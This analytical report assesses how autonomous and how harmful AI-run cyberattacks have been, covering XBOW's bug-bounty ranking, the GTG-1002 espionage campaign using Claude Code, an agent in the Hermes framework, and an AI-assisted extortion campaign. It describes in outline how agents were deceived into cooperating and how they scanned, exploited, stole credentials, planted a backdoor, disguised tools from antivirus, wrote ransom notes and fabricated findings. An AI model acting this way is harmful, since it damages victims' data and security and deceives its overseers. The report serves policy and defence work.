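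How much the reviewers contributed depends on how many findings they threw out, which XBOW hasn't published. De Moor told CyberScoop that between 0 and 10 percent were false positives, depending on the type of flaw. If that's right, the reviewers protected XBOW's score but did little to find the flaws. The engineers' contribution is harder to separate out. XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado* describes Jurado, who works at the company, as one of the world's top bug bounty hunters. When a task takes the agent more than 100 attempts, engineers adjust the system. Their expertise went into the tool, as a chess programmer's goes into a chess program, but it's still fair to credit the tool with the flaws it then finds alone.

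The competition was unequal. XBOW, a company with investors, was competing with individuals, and only 29 percent of those HackerOne surveyed spend 30 hours a week or more on hacking. XBOW spent more on running its agent than it earned in bounties, which nobody who hunts bugs for a living could keep up. HackerOne later ranked individuals separately from AI-powered collectives, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced. Some of the best researchers may not have competed, since consulting work and more prestigious targets can be more attractive. However, 70 percent of the surveyed researchers use AI tools themselves, so XBOW wasn't beating only people who worked by hand. According to TechSpot, XBOW's reputation was nearly 25 percent above that of the closest human.

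XBOW responded to doubts about the US field by climbing further. In *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025), Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, reported in August that its agent had reached first place globally for the second quarter. He considered whether an AI could match a human hacker "decisively answered", and XBOW stopped trying to climb the ranking. HackerOne's posts confirm only the US position.

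The weakest premise is that XBOW's skill carries over to other tasks. XBOW attacks web applications, and most of the flaws it finds belong to a few familiar types. Just over half of those it reported in open-source web applications were cross-site scripting. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, told CyberScoop that XBOW's record consisted mostly of "surface material". Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm by program. This is to be expected, since XBOW is built around validators. In a HackerOne survey, researchers most often named business logic as the weak point of AI tools, with 58 percent choosing it.

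De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's finds as superficial and promised more complex examples. The company had already pointed to a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in GlobalProtect, which gives employees remote access to company networks. Its agent also found a way around the access controls of Redmine, a project-management program. This was a business-logic flaw, but people had helped the agent by hiding pieces of text in places it shouldn't have been able to read, so that finding one would prove the flaw. These few examples show that XBOW could sometimes go beyond the familiar types, but they don't show that it did so as often as an expert.

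Everyone quoted here has something to sell or defend. XBOW announced a $75 million investment on the same day it announced its rank, and later raised $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion (XBOW, 2026). HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell access to human hackers, so they have reason to say customers still need those hackers.

A comparison on identical tasks is better evidence of skill than a ranking. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports one that XBOW had run a year earlier. Professional testing firms built 104 new exercises, each with a hidden flag, and XBOW and human testers attempted the same set. This removes the effects of volume and choice of programme, but it again relies on exercises known to have a solution. Together, the two results make a good case that by mid-2025 an AI system could match skilled people at finding common web flaws,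 and could do so at a volume no individual in the ranking equalled. They don't establish expert skill in hacking generally.

### Which parts of a trigger a ranking can inform

The ranking is mainly evidence of scale. One system produced hundreds of accepted reports in less than a year, which matters for a threshold like OpenAI's High level, where the concern is automation that removes bottlenecks. The ranking doesn't show that finding these flaws became cheaper, since XBOW was losing money and nobody measured what it would have cost human testers to find the same flaws.

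XBOW's method is more informative about exploits than its rank is. The validators usually required the agent to demonstrate an attack, so many of its reports showed more than the crashes that revealed the SQLite flaws. But these were web flaws, which are often easier to exploit than memory flaws. An accepted report also usually describes a flaw the site's owner didn't know about, though a flaw in one company's website is a smaller discovery than one in OpenSSL.

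Waisman called the targets "real, hardened". Some may have been hardened, but joining HackerOne shows only that an owner welcomes testing, and XBOW chose its targets for their expected return. Hackers also earn no points for evading a security team or moving from one machine to the next. The ranking contains no evidence about harm, because the owners had consented to the tests, and a high rank can't demonstrate full autonomy, because HackerOne required human review.

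Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds depend on how much a model adds to the abilities of a person with low or moderate skill. XBOW's results can't show this, because experts built and ran the agent. Testing it would mean giving the same agent to a beginner and comparing the results with what the beginner could do using ordinary scanners.

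## How autonomous the 2025 espionage campaign was

XBOW's agent attacked websites whose owners had invited hackers, and HackerOne's rules required a person to check every finding. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using the coding agent Claude Code to attack organisations without their permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

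Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work to its model and believes this was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Several triggers require autonomy, such as IDAIS's red line on attacks that an AI system executes "autonomously". But people chose every target and approved the major steps, so the model's share of the work doesn't settle whether the campaign meets that requirement.

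### What Anthropic found

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how its models could be dangerous, testified about the campaign under oath in December 2025. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). An automated system flagged suspicious activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive action. Over ten days, staff mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

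The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions without giving a number, and Graham testified that most attempts failed. The group tried to enter 30 organisations, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* incorrectly reports at least 30 breaches in its opening.

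Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the group's choice of targets, the network it used to hide its connections, and its hours, which followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour also overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. These overlaps are probably better evidence than the hours, because infrastructure is harder to fake, but Klein said he could not disclose everything. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group slightly more cautiously, as "likely" China-linked.

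### How people and the model divided the work

The group focused mainly on building a framework, software that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude and combined the results. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. The framework connected the model to open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers.

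Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator of the attacks, but also as an engine inside a larger automated system that tracked progress and moved each attack from phase to phase. Some of the model's apparent autonomy therefore came from ordinary software that people had written. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, a person entered a target and started the framework. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work so that it would cooperate. Claude did very little at this stage.

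In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude examined several targets at once, kept separate records for each, and catalogued hundreds of services and possible entry points. At one organisation that the group compromised, it mapped the internal network and picked out the databases and other valuable systems. Nobody directed the individual steps, but according to Klein, Claude sent its findings to the operators and did not begin to test the target's defences until someone had reviewed them.

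In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. Anthropic's example is a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders make a server send requests for them, including to internal systems they can't reach directly. Claude scanned the target, identified the flaw, researched how to exploit it and wrote the attack code. It checked that the code worked by using a callback, a signal that the targeted server sends to a machine the attackers control. It then wrote a report. After a person read it and approved, Claude used the exploit to enter the network and began listing the services inside.

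The fourth phase required another authorisation. Claude collected passwords and certificates from the systems it had entered, tried them on other systems of its choosing and recorded what each one opened. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic considers the fifth phase, the collection of data, the most autonomous. In one example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure and extracted account details and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges, created a new account as a backdoor, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. A person then read its summary and approved the final selection of data to take.

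The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on the services, credentials and data it found, so that an operator could resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The company can observe only what happens through Claude, so its estimate of the AI's share of the work may leave out whatever those teams did by hand.

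### What the approval gates controlled

In a shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic estimates that each attack had perhaps four to six critical decision points. The main ones came before active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final removal of data. People therefore controlled whether an attack went further, and the model mostly determined how it was carried out.

The human approvals came later than this description suggests. In Anthropic's example, the callback test came before the exploitation report that the operator reviewed, so Claude had probably sent attack traffic to the victim before anyone approved exploitation. In the database example, Claude created the backdoor and downloaded the data before the last approval.

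The effect of that approval depends on where the data went. Anthropic refers only to a "local system". MITRE ATT&CK interprets this as preparing the data inside the victim's network before removing it. If the system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network before the approval, and the operator decided only what to keep.

Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals, which would also help show how much control they had. Rejecting half would mean they were directing the attack, but the approval steps were close to a formality if the operators accepted nearly everything after a quick look.

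### Time, tasks and decisions

Anthropic timed both of its examples. Claude took one to four hours to find and use the flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. The operator's share of the total time was therefore between just under 1 percent (2 minutes and four hours) and about 14 percent (10 minutes and one hour). In the database example, Claude took two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes, which also gives a range of about 1 to 14 percent. If the longer runs needed the longer reviews, the operator's share was about 3 to 5 percent in both examples.

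These figures are mostly lower than the 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people, so the company was probably not measuring time, unless its examples are unusually automated. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. But that percentage depends on how the work is divided into tasks, which Anthropic has not explained. Scanning a thousand computers can count as one task or a thousand, and approving an attack on a government agency can count as one task among hundreds.

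Graham also estimated, in a comparison he called preliminary, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. That makes the human share of the work one-eleventh, or about 9 percent.

All these measures leave out the time people spent building the framework. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 200 hours. Spread over 30 targets, that adds 6 hours and 40 minutes of human work to each. Adding this to the times in both examples raises the human share to between 40 and 70 percent. If the group reused the framework on 3,000 targets, the same 200 hours would add only 4 minutes to each. A fair measure of human effort therefore depends on how long the group used the framework, and Anthropic's ban may have cut that use short.

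Anthropic also regards the speed of the activity as proof of autonomy. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each request, but it doesn't show who made the decisions, because an ordinary program working through a list of prompts can send them just as quickly. The attacks also ran in parallel, and three requests per second spread evenly across 30 targets would be one request to each target every ten seconds.

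| What one counts | Human share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the two examples | 1–14% | 2–20 human minutes against 1–6 hours of AI work |
| Time including the framework | 40–70% | Invented figure of 200 hours, spread over 30 targets |
| Tasks | 10–20% | Anthropic's estimate, with no published list of tasks |
| Equivalent labour | About 9% | One manager and the work of ten people |
| Choice of targets | 100% | Operators entered them |
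| Approvals at the gates | 100% | Perhaps four to six per attack |

The table omits the nontrivial choices Claude made between the gates because nobody has counted them. Claude chose which flaw to pursue and which credentials to try where, and judged which stolen data looked valuable. People directed the attacks much more closely in the data-extortion case Anthropic reported in August.

### Whether the attackers needed the gates

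The campaign was autonomous in the sense that the AI carried out many steps without a prompt for each. Big Sleep's search of SQLite was autonomous in the same sense, and few people consider that alarming in itself.

OpenAI's Critical level sets a higher standard. Its second route allows a person to give the model a broad goal, so the campaign could still qualify even though people chose the targets. But the model must then achieve that goal without further help, and in this campaign it had to wait for approval several times.

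*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) sets a still stricter standard, which includes adaptation and self-improvement among the activities of such agents. An agent might start more copies of itself or improve the software that connects it to its tools. In the 2025 campaign, people had built that software.

A capability threshold, though, concerns what a model can do, and the attackers may have kept the approval gates by choice. A spy agency has good reasons to approve an attack on a foreign government before it happens, however capable its software is. If the framework would have produced the same results without the gates, the model was capable of more autonomy than the campaign showed.

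Some evidence suggests that the attackers needed the human approval gates. Klein said that "you still need a human operator." Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. According to Anthropic, the operators had to validate its results carefully, and this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

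Software could catch some of these errors, such as invented passwords, but it can't test whether a document is worth stealing, so the last gate was probably harder to remove than the first. Careful validation at every gate seems unlikely, because someone who spends two minutes reviewing up to four hours of work can't have checked much of it. Anthropic may have left out time spent checking elsewhere, though.

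The most direct way to find out would be to test the same framework with the gates removed, but Anthropic has not published such a test.

### What the critics doubted

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or fingerprints of their files. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray explains that without these indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them too. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

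Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later testified that these partners included other leading AI developers. Private sharing answers part of the complaint, since some defenders could use the information, but it doesn't help organisations without such agreements or let the public check Anthropic's account.

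Publishing the indicators would not have settled the dispute about autonomy, because an internet address can link an attack to a group but can't show whether a person approved the attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, code samples, the model's failures and how often people had to intervene. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones ordinary tools could have done as well.

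Independent researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing security products could detect them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compare AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has automated parts of attacks for decades. Anthropic agrees that the tools were off-the-shelf, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

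This is a strong objection to any claim of novelty but a weak one to the claim of autonomy, because an agent can use old tools without supervision. The comparison with Metasploit is also inexact, because Metasploit runs the exploit its user selects, whereas Claude used the results of one step to select the next.

Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that succeeded so rarely, and asked whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody has published that comparison. But a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little human time. If an operator spent 30 minutes on each target, the upper end of Anthropic's two examples combined, attacking all 30 organisations would take 15 hours. The attackers would also have to build the framework and accept a greater risk of detection.

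Anthropic's 90 percent figure is the AI's share of the work, not its success rate, so it can be that high even though most of the attacks failed. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, treated it as a success rate when he found it hard to believe that models gave attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while other users struggled with refusals and nonsense.

The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest too. The Stack also reports that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief claimed that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Heelan, who later ran the experiment on the Linux kernel, pointed out that the model had apparently invented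 both the flaw and the fix.

That episode and the corrected request rate are reasons to treat Anthropic's numbers with caution. But the company also admitted that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed, and it volunteered the model's failures. Graham's testimony under oath makes it less likely that the company invented the numbers, though they could still be poor estimates.

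It also seemed odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted attention and were sending Washington a message. Graham said Claude was probably the best tool available. His explanation requires fewer assumptions and fits the group's considerable efforts to hide.

### What later accounts added

Later official and reference accounts rest largely on Anthropic's evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (November 2025) drew on Anthropic's report and described the operation as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". At the December hearing, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said that such campaigns could now run with little to no human interaction. Graham's written testimony for the same hearing contradicts this,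 describing an attack that "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points.

MITRE's entry describes the campaign in the standard terms of its catalogue, as one critic had said Anthropic should have done. The entry closely matches Anthropic's account and doesn't provide a separate check on how much of the work the AI did.

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries, and that the group, GTG-1002, used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The median among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity was 16, and several accounts that it considered low-risk exceeded 30. The number of techniques therefore didn't set GTG-1002 apart, but the researchers thought the way its framework chained them together did.

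The group scored 100, the maximum, on Anthropic's own risk scale. The scale combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so a score of 100 doesn't mean the campaign was fully autonomous. A more useful comparison is how many accounts used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5 percent, did this, so Claude's work in the fourth phase was still unusual months later.

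### Later attacks with fewer gates

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case with better evidence. A Chinese-speaking hacker was using the Chinese model DeepSeek through an agent framework called Hermes. In response to a command, the agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed the hacker's scripts, target lists and session logs to the internet, so Unit 42 could read what the agent had done instead of inferring it.

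The logs of one session in May 2026 contain a single instruction from the hacker, though there may have been others that the researchers could not recover. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that system's settings blocked the attack.

The agent then stopped targeting Langflow and looked for a better target. It compared the popularity of ten product families, searched for recent exploits and settled on n8n, an office-automation program with about 647,000 installations visible online. It sampled about 100 of the some 25,000 installations in China, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other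 systems and failed there too.

This agent was more autonomous in its decisions than Claude had been in the espionage campaign. It chose the product, the flaw and the individual targets, and the recovered logs contain no approval gate. But it achieved less than Claude had. Every confirmed success in the case, including the theft of data from three organisations and the execution of commands on 11 other systems, came from attacks that the hacker ran manually.

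Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that the workflow confirms a functional, end-to-end autonomous capability. The logs support only the narrower conclusion that the agent could choose targets and attempt known exploits without supervision. The agent never got inside a system, so the logs contain no evidence that it could have carried out the later stages of an intrusion. Unit 42 sells protection against such attacks, but it published enough detail for readers to see the agent's failures.

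Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the approach GTG-1002 used had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. This time the company included technical indicators for several groups. One of them, a Russian espionage group called GTG-20006, had agents that monitored whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind these workflows.

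Although people designed that loop, it comes closer to the adaptation described in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* than anything in the 2025 campaign. Microsoft had already reported in July on the group's method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel wifi. That report supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily of how much the AI did.

In most of the operations that Anthropic described in September, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In at least one, a Russian-speaking criminal group ran agents that searched web applications for flaws and exploited them in a single unsupervised process, with no human approval before exploitation.

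## How much harm the AI-run intrusions did

IDAIS's red line covers only cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." The 2025 case with the clearest financial figures is the data-extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August, in which one hacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations.

### The August 2025 extortion campaign

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the hacker ran Claude Code on Kali Linux and gave it a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing and set out the hacker's preferred methods. Claude scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to log in remotely, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. GTG-1002 also ran Claude Code on Kali Linux soon afterwards.

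Inside a network, Claude picked out the important servers, extracted passwords and advised the hacker on how to reach other machines. It disguised a tunnelling tool, which carries an intruder's traffic past a firewall, to hide it from Microsoft's antivirus program. When the first disguises failed, it suggested others. The hacker also had it make malicious programs look like Microsoft's own.

The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several health-care providers. Claude extracted Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export controls. The hacker threatened to publish the stolen data instead of using the usual ransomware tactic of encrypting the victims' files. Claude analysed the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that appeared when the victims' computers started up. It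 also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

Accounts differ on how skilled the hacker was. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills. Anthropic's case study calls the operation sophisticated and does not call the hacker unskilled. The report's summary mentions people with few technical skills, but its example is ransomware development, a separate case. Jacob Klein of Anthropic, quoted by OODA Loop, said that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have taken a team. The file of preferred methods also suggests some experience, so Klein's description is probably more accurate.

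The campaign's length is also unclear. Anthropic counts 17 organisations "in just the last month", while Gizmodo reports that the operation ran for over three months. Both could be right if the hacker started slowly or if Anthropic counted only the most recent victims.

### What the demands add up to

Anthropic gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. The Japan Times (2025) repeats the first version and Gizmodo the second. Anthropic mentions no payments, and Gizmodo reports that it is unclear how many victims paid or how much. Public Citizen's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait* states that the hack "extorted at least 17 companies". Anthropic wrote only that the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including public bodies, and didn't say how many received a demand.

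If all 17 had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million. At $75,000 each, it would have been about $1.3 million. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but even at $1 million each the total would have been only $17 million.

The table compares $8.5 million with the damage figures in several triggers and laws. xAI and SB 53, a California law on large AI developers approved in September 2025, both use $1 billion. Karnofsky's criteria use $10 billion and $100 billion. The estimated damage from NotPetya was also $10 billion.

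| Damage figure | Share that $8.5 million represents | Average loss at which 17 victims would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (xAI, SB 53) | 0.85% | $59 million |
| $10 billion (Karnofsky's lower figure, NotPetya) | 0.085% | $588 million |
| $100 billion (Karnofsky's higher figure) | 0.0085% | $5.9 billion |

Even victims who refuse to pay a ransom have to pay for investigators, lawyers and new equipment. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) cites IBM's estimate that an average data breach cost about $4.4 million in 2025, and more than $10 million in the United States. If seventeen breaches each cost the US average and every ransom was also paid, the total would be roughly $180 million. That is 18 percent of xAI's figure and less than 2 percent of Karnofsky's lower one.

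The real cost may have been much smaller. In a UK government survey, the average cost of a business's worst incident was £8,260, about one four-hundredth of IBM's average, even counting only businesses that suffered some loss or disruption. The survey includes many small firms, and fewer than 80 large ones supplied cost data, so it probably understates what a defence contractor would pay. But because the two averages are so far apart, the number of victims alone gives little idea of the total cost.

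None of these totals is close to catastrophic, but the IDAIS line on cyberattacks covers any "serious" losses and sets no amount. A demand for $75,000 could be serious for a small religious institution. However, IDAIS put that line beside one on weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that the signatories had larger losses in mind.

It also matters whether a threshold applies to one event or to a cumulative total. If the hacker had attacked 17 organisations every month for a year and collected $500,000 from each, the annual total would have been $102 million. About ten such hackers would reach $1 billion a year, and about a hundred would reach $10 billion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, point out that company safety policies typically focus on single large events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the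 risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". It doesn't require a single event, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this wording could cover a large increase in smaller attacks.

### Harm that has no price

Harm from espionage is harder to measure than harm from extortion, where the ransom demand at least shows how much the attacker hopes to gain. The published accounts of GTG-1002's spying campaign include no estimate of the value of what the group stole. Its victims might have spent a few million dollars each on repairs, but that would be a poor measure of what a foreign government learned.

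Karnofsky's example of this problem is the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal government's workforce. He thinks its most important effect was arguably the blow to US covert operations in China, and he doesn't know how to express that in dollars. Estimating the effect of making such thefts easier is harder still.

Economists have tried to estimate the value of stolen secrets from how a company's shares move after a breach, or from the sums in corporate espionage cases. Lukosiute and colleagues consider these methods too unreliable for their own estimate, because many other things affect a company's results. A victim that discovers a theft may not know for a long time what the thieves took or how they might use it, and some victims never discover the theft. The Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon had access to some networks for up to five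 years before anyone noticed.

Some companies' definitions of catastrophe count deaths or injuries as well as money. xAI's threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion, which works out to $10 million per death. OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, which works out to very roughly $100 million per person. The companies may not have intended these as exchange rates, and the tenfold difference suggests that they didn't coordinate them. Neither definition includes an equivalent number of stolen personnel files or weapons documents.

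Officials could apply "equivalent harm" to espionage by comparing a theft with past ones instead of putting a price on it. Most could probably judge whether a loss was as bad as the Office of Personnel Management breach. But they would need to know what the intruders took and be willing to disclose enough for others to check the judgment. Neither condition holds for the 2025 espionage campaign, so its harm could be far greater than that of the extortion case or quite small.

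The extortion case also did harm that hasn't been given a dollar value. Patients whose records the hacker took may suffer even if the hospital never pays, and the defence documents could be worth more to a foreign government than to the contractor. But the hacker left files unencrypted, so the victims could keep working, and Anthropic doesn't report any interruption to medical care or emergency services.

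### How much of the harm to assign to the AI

The harm due to AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the espionage campaign, but Claude's share of the harm could differ. If the spies would have stolen the same documents without Claude, it saved them labour but caused the victims no extra loss.

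If the extortionist could have attacked five organisations in the month by hand, the AI would account for 12 of the 17 victims, and for $6 million of the $8.5 million if every victim paid in full. If the hacker couldn't have attacked anyone alone, the AI would account for all the victims and losses. If a gang would otherwise have made the same 17 attacks, the AI would account for none of these losses, though the people it replaced would be free to attack someone else.

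The AI's share of the harm is harder to estimate if the hacker could have carried out the same attacks without it, but more slowly. If the hacker would have taken three months to attack the same 17 victims and then retired, the AI only made the losses happen sooner. But criminals who finish early usually look for more victims, and Anthropic's simulated version of this hacker's instructions includes an order for Claude to move on to the next victim when an attack is complete. A hacker who keeps going and works three times as fast attacks three times as many victims a year, so two-thirds of the harm is due to the AI.

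The answer therefore depends heavily on the hacker's skill. If Jackson and colleagues are right, the AI probably accounts for most of the harm, because a person with limited skill could not have done much without it. Klein's description implies that the AI helped an already dangerous hacker do more. Anthropic says only that the attacks would have been harder and taken longer to carry out manually. Schneier, in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, calls the case a significant improvement over what was possible even a few years ago, which is plausible but unquantified.

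Lukosiute and colleagues explain that AI can also increase the loss per victim, for example by helping a thief find the most valuable files. In the extortion case, Claude read the victims' accounts before recommending a ransom. It is unknown whether this raised the demands, made them more realistic, or persuaded anyone to pay.

Not every trigger needs this calculation. IDAIS's trigger depends on whether the AI executed the attack, so an attack that a skilled person could have made just as well still counts. Google DeepMind's threshold counts only additional expected harm. The extortion case could therefore be fairly serious by IDAIS's standard and minor by DeepMind's. However, IDAIS's standard also requires autonomy, and Jackson and colleagues say people remained heavily involved.

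### What the data of 2026 show about losses

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year: $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to organisations, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. AI would therefore have to increase the total by only 0.2 percent to add $1 billion, which is xAI's figure, or by 2 percent to add $10 billion, which is Karnofsky's lower figure. These comparisons apply only if annual totals count.

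Nobody would be able to see either increase in the data, because the estimate's 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers' method shows why the range is so wide. For organisations, they multiplied the UK survey's average cost of the worst incident by three to allow for all the other incidents in a year, then scaled the result up to the whole British economy and to the world. They say the factor of three is a guess. Changing it to four would add more than $50 billion, at least five times the increase needed to reach Karnofsky's lower figure.

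The 2026 figures that mention AI mostly measure activity rather than loss. The Paris Peace Forum cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries using AI rose about 89 percent in 2025. It also cites Unit 42's finding that the fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes from first entry to removing data, about four times as fast as a year earlier. In November, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported the agency's warning that AI is also shortening the time attackers need to exploit flaws. Faster and more frequent attacks will probably cost more, but the Forum says most published cost estimates don't separate out AI's share.

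The harm is hard to measure partly because no organisation sees a whole attack. The developer of a model sees the attacker's prompts but often not what happened to the victim. Network and device security companies see the intrusion but usually can't tell whether an AI was behind it. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, the developer sees almost nothing. There is also no agreed standard for labelling an incident as AI-related. The Forum warns that even pooling everyone's records might not reveal whether AI made a particular attack worse.

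Some entries in public databases are not incidents in the ordinary sense. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of a survey by the security vendor Bitdefender, in which 59.2 percent of respondents reported AI-driven social engineering (attempts to trick people) in the past year. Few victims can tell whether a person or a model wrote a deceptive email, so this figure may reflect respondents' suspicions more than actual events.

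Anthropic's own reports are more detailed, but their cases are not a representative sample. The company said in September 2026 that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. CyberScoop lists among them a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters. Such cases can show that a kind of attack is possible, but adding up their losses, even if Anthropic knew them, would not give the total for AI-enabled crime.

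Better data may come from the AI-Cyber Threat Index, which will combine observations from several kinds of observers. The Paris Peace Forum promised its first edition for November 2026. Participants in French president Emmanuel Macron's October talks backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware, across a representative set of crimes instead of relying on total losses. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether the combined effect had crossed a threshold.

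### Whether to wait for a large loss

People who want a low threshold can cite these gaps in the data. If the data would not show a $10 billion increase, a trigger based on observed losses might never be met, or might be met only after a disaster too big to miss. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, used the extortion case to argue that regulation can't wait, and Jackson and colleagues want thresholds set before large-scale harm occurs.

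Rapid progress strengthens their argument. The Paris Peace Forum cites the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling about every four months in early 2026. Nobody has shown that losses grow at the same rate. If they did, they would increase eightfold in a year, so work on a safeguard that takes a year to build would have to start when losses were an eighth of the level it was meant to prevent.

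The argument for a high bar, which also underlies Karnofsky's large figures, is that delay does harm too, so a measure should prevent more expected harm than it causes. A halt would delay applications such as cyber defence, and better defences could offset some or all of the harm from attackers. Lukosiute and colleagues caution that large companies and rich countries would benefit most, while hospitals and small organisations, which were among the extortionist's victims, might get less help.

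Suppose that a halt would cost $1 billion and would reliably prevent a $10 billion catastrophe. The halt would be worthwhile on Karnofsky's principle if the chance of the catastrophe were above 10 percent. The $8.5 million loss from the extortion case hardly affects that calculation, but the case would matter if it made the catastrophe look more likely. Whether it does is unclear. The case showed that one person with an AI agent could attack many organisations quickly, but the hacker looked for systems that were already vulnerable, and a catastrophe on the scale of NotPetya would probably require much more than that.

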